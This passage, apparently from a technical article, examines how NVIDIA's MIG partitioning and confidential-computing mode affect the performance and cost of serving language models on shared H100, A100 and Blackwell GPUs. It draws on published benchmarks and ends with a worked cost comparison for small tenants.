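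Larger instances leave fewer SMs idle. On the H100 PCIe, which has 114 SMs, a 4g.40gb instance has 62 and a 3g.40gb instance has 46, so the pair leaves only six idle.

Seven of the smallest instances also leave an eighth of the memory unused, because MIG divides memory into eighths and gives each of these instances one. On Scaleway's H100, each has 9.62 GiB, about 67 GiB in total, compared with 79 GiB for an instance that covers the whole GPU. The operator can use the last eighth by making one of the seven a 1g.20gb instance, which has twice the memory but the same number of SMs.

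If every tenant needs that much memory, however, an H100 runs out of memory while about half of its SMs are still idle. According to NVIDIA, the GPU can hold only four 1g.20gb instances, which together use nearly all the memory but only 56 of the 114 SMs.

The positions of existing instances also limit which new ones fit. A 3g.40gb instance can start at only two places on an H100. One small instance in each half of the GPU therefore blocks it, even though five of seven SM slices and six of eight memory slices are still free.

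### Fixed sizes and large models

A tenant whose model needs slightly more memory than one profile offers has to rent the next size up. For example, a 16 GB model with eight billion parameters does not fit in the H100's smallest instance. It fits in a 20 GB instance but leaves only about 5 GB for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for each request in progress. A small cache limits how many requests the server can process together.

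The largest models do not fit in a MIG instance. *C2CServe* (2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights need about 140 GB, more than the 96 GB on an entire GH200. Operators usually split such a model across several GPUs. AWS notes that tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across GPUs, requires whole GPUs instead of MIG instances.

Even a model that fits may run slowly, because a small instance has less memory bandwidth. To generate one token for a single request, the GPU has to read nearly all the model's weights. According to *C2CServe*, a GH200 reads its memory at 4.0 TB/s, but its smallest instance gets only 0.5 TB/s. A three-billion-parameter model has 6 GB of weights, so each token takes at least 12 milliseconds on the small instance and 1.5 milliseconds on the whole GPU.

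People who share GPUs between language models often choose MPS over MIG. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) calls MPS the preferred mechanism, citing MIG's coarse partition sizes, limited memory and reconfiguration overhead. But MPS is a poor substitute when tenants distrust each other, because it leaves the caches and memory channels shared.

Reconfiguration is disruptive because the operator has to empty an instance before resizing it. A server that is answering requests must finish or move them, stop, and load its model again in the new instance. NVIDIA says the operator must destroy every instance and turn MIG mode off to get back an undivided A100. Recent versions of Kubernetes can create instances on demand, and Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* describes this feature as on by default from version 1.36. This saves the administrator some work,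 but running models still have to stop before their instances can change size.

### How fast models run under MIG

*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* compared MIG, MPS and ordinary time-slicing on a 40 GB A100. For each of six image-recognition networks, the researchers found the highest rate at which every inference finished on time. They tested each network alone, first on the whole GPU and then in a 3g.20gb instance, which has three sevenths of the SMs.

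The instance was 20% slower for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized network, processing 76 images per second instead of 95. It was 16% slower for the small MobileNetV2. The two largest networks ran at the same rate in both cases. This is surprising because the same paper found that throughput for one of them, ConvNeXt Large, grew in proportion to instance size. The maximum rates depended on the slowest inferences, so occasional delays outside the SMs may have limited them.

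Two 3g.20gb instances can together process 152 images per second with ViT-B/16, 60% more than one copy of the model on the whole GPU. A single copy that processes one image at a time can't fully use an A100.

The researchers then ran two copies of a network together and counted missed deadlines. With the medium-sized network, the copies missed almost none under MIG, more under MPS, and the most when they took turns. With the largest network, a few inferences were late even under MIG. The smallest network rarely missed a deadline under any arrangement. MIG therefore helps most when tenants have enough work to interfere with each other.

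Small instances can also reduce performance. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) tested a scheduler for short GPU jobs that start on demand. Splitting an A30 into two instances raised the average latency because some jobs ran much more slowly with fewer SMs. MPS without the scheduler was 3% to 240% slower than the scheduler alone, but combining the two reduced latency by up to 80%.

These results suggest that MPS can be faster than MIG if something controls how much work reaches the GPU at once. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that MPS is unsuitable for time-sensitive language model services without such control, because contention often makes the slowest response times unpredictable.

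Dividing a GPU usually increases total throughput by far less than sevenfold. *Managing Multi Instance GPUs for High Throughput and Energy Savings* (2025) reports that MIG increased an A100's throughput by 24% to 58% on mixtures of neural-network training jobs. The paper attributes the weaker results to heavy data transfers over a link that all instances share. A language model that stays in GPU memory uses that link much less, so it might gain more.

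### Where confidential mode spends its time

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the SMs work on decrypted data. It mainly slows communication between the CPU and the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured these delays on a server with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs with the mode on and off. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the technology.

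Large transfers ran at up to about 10 GB/s, and encryption used about three quarters of one CPU core. More threads did not help because each GPU encrypts through a single secure session. With 16 threads, the rate to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. In another test in the same paper, the rate was 3.5 GB/s with confidential computing on and 51.6 GB/s with it off.

Transfer speed matters most when a model loads. At these rates, copying a 16 GB model takes about 0.3 seconds in ordinary mode and between 1.6 and 4.6 seconds in confidential mode. This delay occurs once if the server keeps the model in GPU memory, but at every swap if it switches between models.

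Kernel launches add a delay throughout a model's work. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the driver has to encrypt the command. The added time per token step (one round in which the server generates a token for every request in the batch) is therefore roughly

c = n × 12 microseconds,

where n is the number of launches in the step. Asad and Grunseid tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on the serving program vLLM, which issued about 185 launches per step. The formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured delay was 2.28.

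Longer computations hide this delay because it stays the same while the step grows. If a step normally takes time t, the share of throughput lost is

c / (t + c).

In the vLLM test, t was 4.51 milliseconds, so the server lost about 34%. If a larger model or batch took 20 milliseconds per step with the same number of launches, the loss would be 10%. At 100 milliseconds it would be 2%.

Software can also use CUDA graphs to reduce the number of launches, so the CPU encrypts one command for many kernels. In a synthetic test with about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU launched the kernels separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it launched them all as one graph.

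Copying new tokens from the GPU to the CPU after each step causes a further delay. Serving software normally does this while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread lets the main program continue.

### What benchmarks have found

Other researchers have measured the combined effect of these delays. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented an H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) rented one from Microsoft Azure for *Confidential LLM Inference* and also tested CPUs without a GPU. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100 between three models for *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. NVIDIA has published its own figures for the B300.

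The table shows how much throughput each system lost compared with ordinary mode. MoE marks the mixture-of-experts models.

| Source | GPU | Model | Load and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
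| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once, modified SGLang | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (MoE) | 32 requests at once, modified SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (MoE) | 32 requests at once, modified SGLang | about 3% |
| NVIDIA's own figures | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B (MoE) | 4–256 requests at once, modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
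| Chrapek and colleagues | one H100 | Llama2 7B | various batch and input sizes, vLLM | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100 | three models of 7–8 billion parameters | swapping models | 31–41% |

Some of these percentages differ from those in the papers. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential throughput. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that ordinary mode was 45% to 70% faster, which means confidential mode was 31% to 41% slower.

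### Why the results differ

The largest gap in the table comes from software. SGLang, another program for serving language models, normally reads tokens back while the GPU computes, but the standard version could not do this in confidential mode. With Qwen3-8B and 64 requests in progress, the GPU was then busy 57% of the time, compared with 74% in ordinary mode.

The result of under 1% came from a much larger model, whose longer steps would have hidden some of the delay anyway. But Asad and Grunseid report that the worker thread cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode, so the software change seems to account for most of the improvement. Even with this change, the loss on Qwen2.5-72B reached 6.5% for requests with long inputs and outputs.

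Model swapping explains the high losses that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found. Their server held one model at a time, and the GPU was idle mostly while the next one loaded. Once loaded, a model processed requests at about the same rate in confidential mode as in ordinary mode. With a deadline of 40 seconds, the server completed about 70% of requests on time in ordinary mode and 50% in confidential mode. With a deadline of 80 seconds, it completed over 90% in both.

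When several Blackwell GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. They exchange the most while processing the prompt, so encryption causes a proportionally larger slowdown when the answer is short. With eight B200s and a 1,024-token prompt, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% when it generated 256 tokens but only 1.1% when it generated 2,048. The figure of about 3% in the table comes from repeated tests of the longer case. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

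In Wang and colleagues' study, the average wait for the first token at fixed request rates rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B, from about 280 to 341 seconds, and by 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Such long waits suggest that the server was overloaded. Mistral-7B requests arrived at 10 per second, but in a separate test the server completed at most 1.54 per second. Most of the wait was therefore probably time in the queue, so these figures show how reduced capacity lengthens a queue, not how long encryption delays one request.

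The separate test kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Confidential mode increased Mistral-7B's median wait for the first token by 2% to 6% under heavy load, and the wait was shorter at two lighter loads. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode with 32 requests in progress, while in ordinary mode it reached 1.01 with 40. An operator who tested only light loads could therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

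Wang and colleagues measured losses two to four times as large as those Chrapek and colleagues measured on similar hardware, and the reason is unclear. The two teams used different CPUs and models, and Wang and colleagues do not report which serving software they used or which operations took the extra time.

NVIDIA's headline figure for confidential mode is 98% of normal performance, which is near the better end of its own results. Throughput across the seven loads NVIDIA tested averaged about 95% of normal with 1,024-token inputs and 97% with 8,192-token inputs.

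As early as 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues reported low performance losses from confidential computing in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*: below 7% for most requests and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100. But that model generated only about 2.5 tokens per second, so each step took around 400 milliseconds and a few milliseconds of extra delay made no visible difference.

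### A small model on a whole GPU

Confidential mode can cost far more than its benchmarks suggest, because NVIDIA supports it only with whole GPUs. Consider seven tenants, each serving a model that needs about a seventh of an H100. The comparison makes these assumptions:

- An H100 PCIe costs $3 an hour in either mode. This is a round figure, not a quoted price.
- Each model and its key-value cache fit in the 9.62 GiB of a 1g.10gb instance.
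- Each tenant's demand is steady and fills one instance, but would use only a seventh of a whole GPU.
- The operator rents out all seven instances, divides the price equally and charges nothing extra for managing them.
- Confidential mode reduces throughput by 15%, as it did for Mistral-7B.
- CPU, storage and network costs are the same in every case.

| Arrangement | GPUs for seven tenants | Cost per tenant | Capacity in use on each GPU |
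|---|---|---|---|
| One MIG instance each | 1 | $0.43 an hour | all that the instances provide |
| One whole GPU each | 7 | $3.00 an hour | 14% |
| One whole GPU each, confidential mode | 7 | $3.00 an hour | 17% |

Moving each tenant from an instance to a whole GPU multiplies the tenant's cost by seven. Confidential mode then adds nothing to the bill, because the GPU has enough spare capacity to absorb the slowdown. Even a 39% loss, the worst in the benchmark table apart from model swapping, would raise the capacity in use to only 23%.

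If NVIDIA supported confidential MIG instances and operators could rent them out in any size, encryption would add between 7 and 27 cents an hour to each tenant's price, while losing the ability to share a GPU adds $2.57. With a 15% loss from encryption, each tenant would need 1 / 0.85, or 1.18, times as much capacity and would pay $0.50 an hour instead of $0.43. With a 39% loss, the price would be $0.70.

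The price gap between an instance and a whole GPU shrinks if the operator can't rent out every instance. If only four of the seven were rented, each tenant would have to pay $0.75 an hour to cover the GPU's cost, and a whole GPU would cost four times as much. A tenant with uneven demand may also need a larger instance for its busiest periods, while a whole GPU would already have enough capacity.

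A tenant with several small models can avoid much of the waste by running them all on its own GPU. It can use MIG or MPS to run them side by side in ordinary mode, but they would have to take turns in confidential mode.

For a large service, the slowdown from encryption adds more expense than losing the ability to share GPUs. A company whose traffic fills ten H100s would rent whole GPUs even if it could share them. If confidential mode reduced its throughput by 15%, it would need 10 / 0.85, or about 11.8, GPUs to handle the same traffic, so it would have to rent 12, which is 20% more.

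A tenant with a small model could look for a cheaper GPU that supports confidential mode, or do without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B on Intel server CPUs inside a confidential virtual machine and compared the cost per token with that of a confidential H100. At small batch sizes, the H100 cost up to twice as much, because the tenant paid for computing power the model did not use. At a batch size of 128, the two cost about the same. Longer inputs also reduced the CPU's cost advantage, which fell from 86% to nothing at a batch size of four, and the GPU was about 10% cheaper on the longest inputs.
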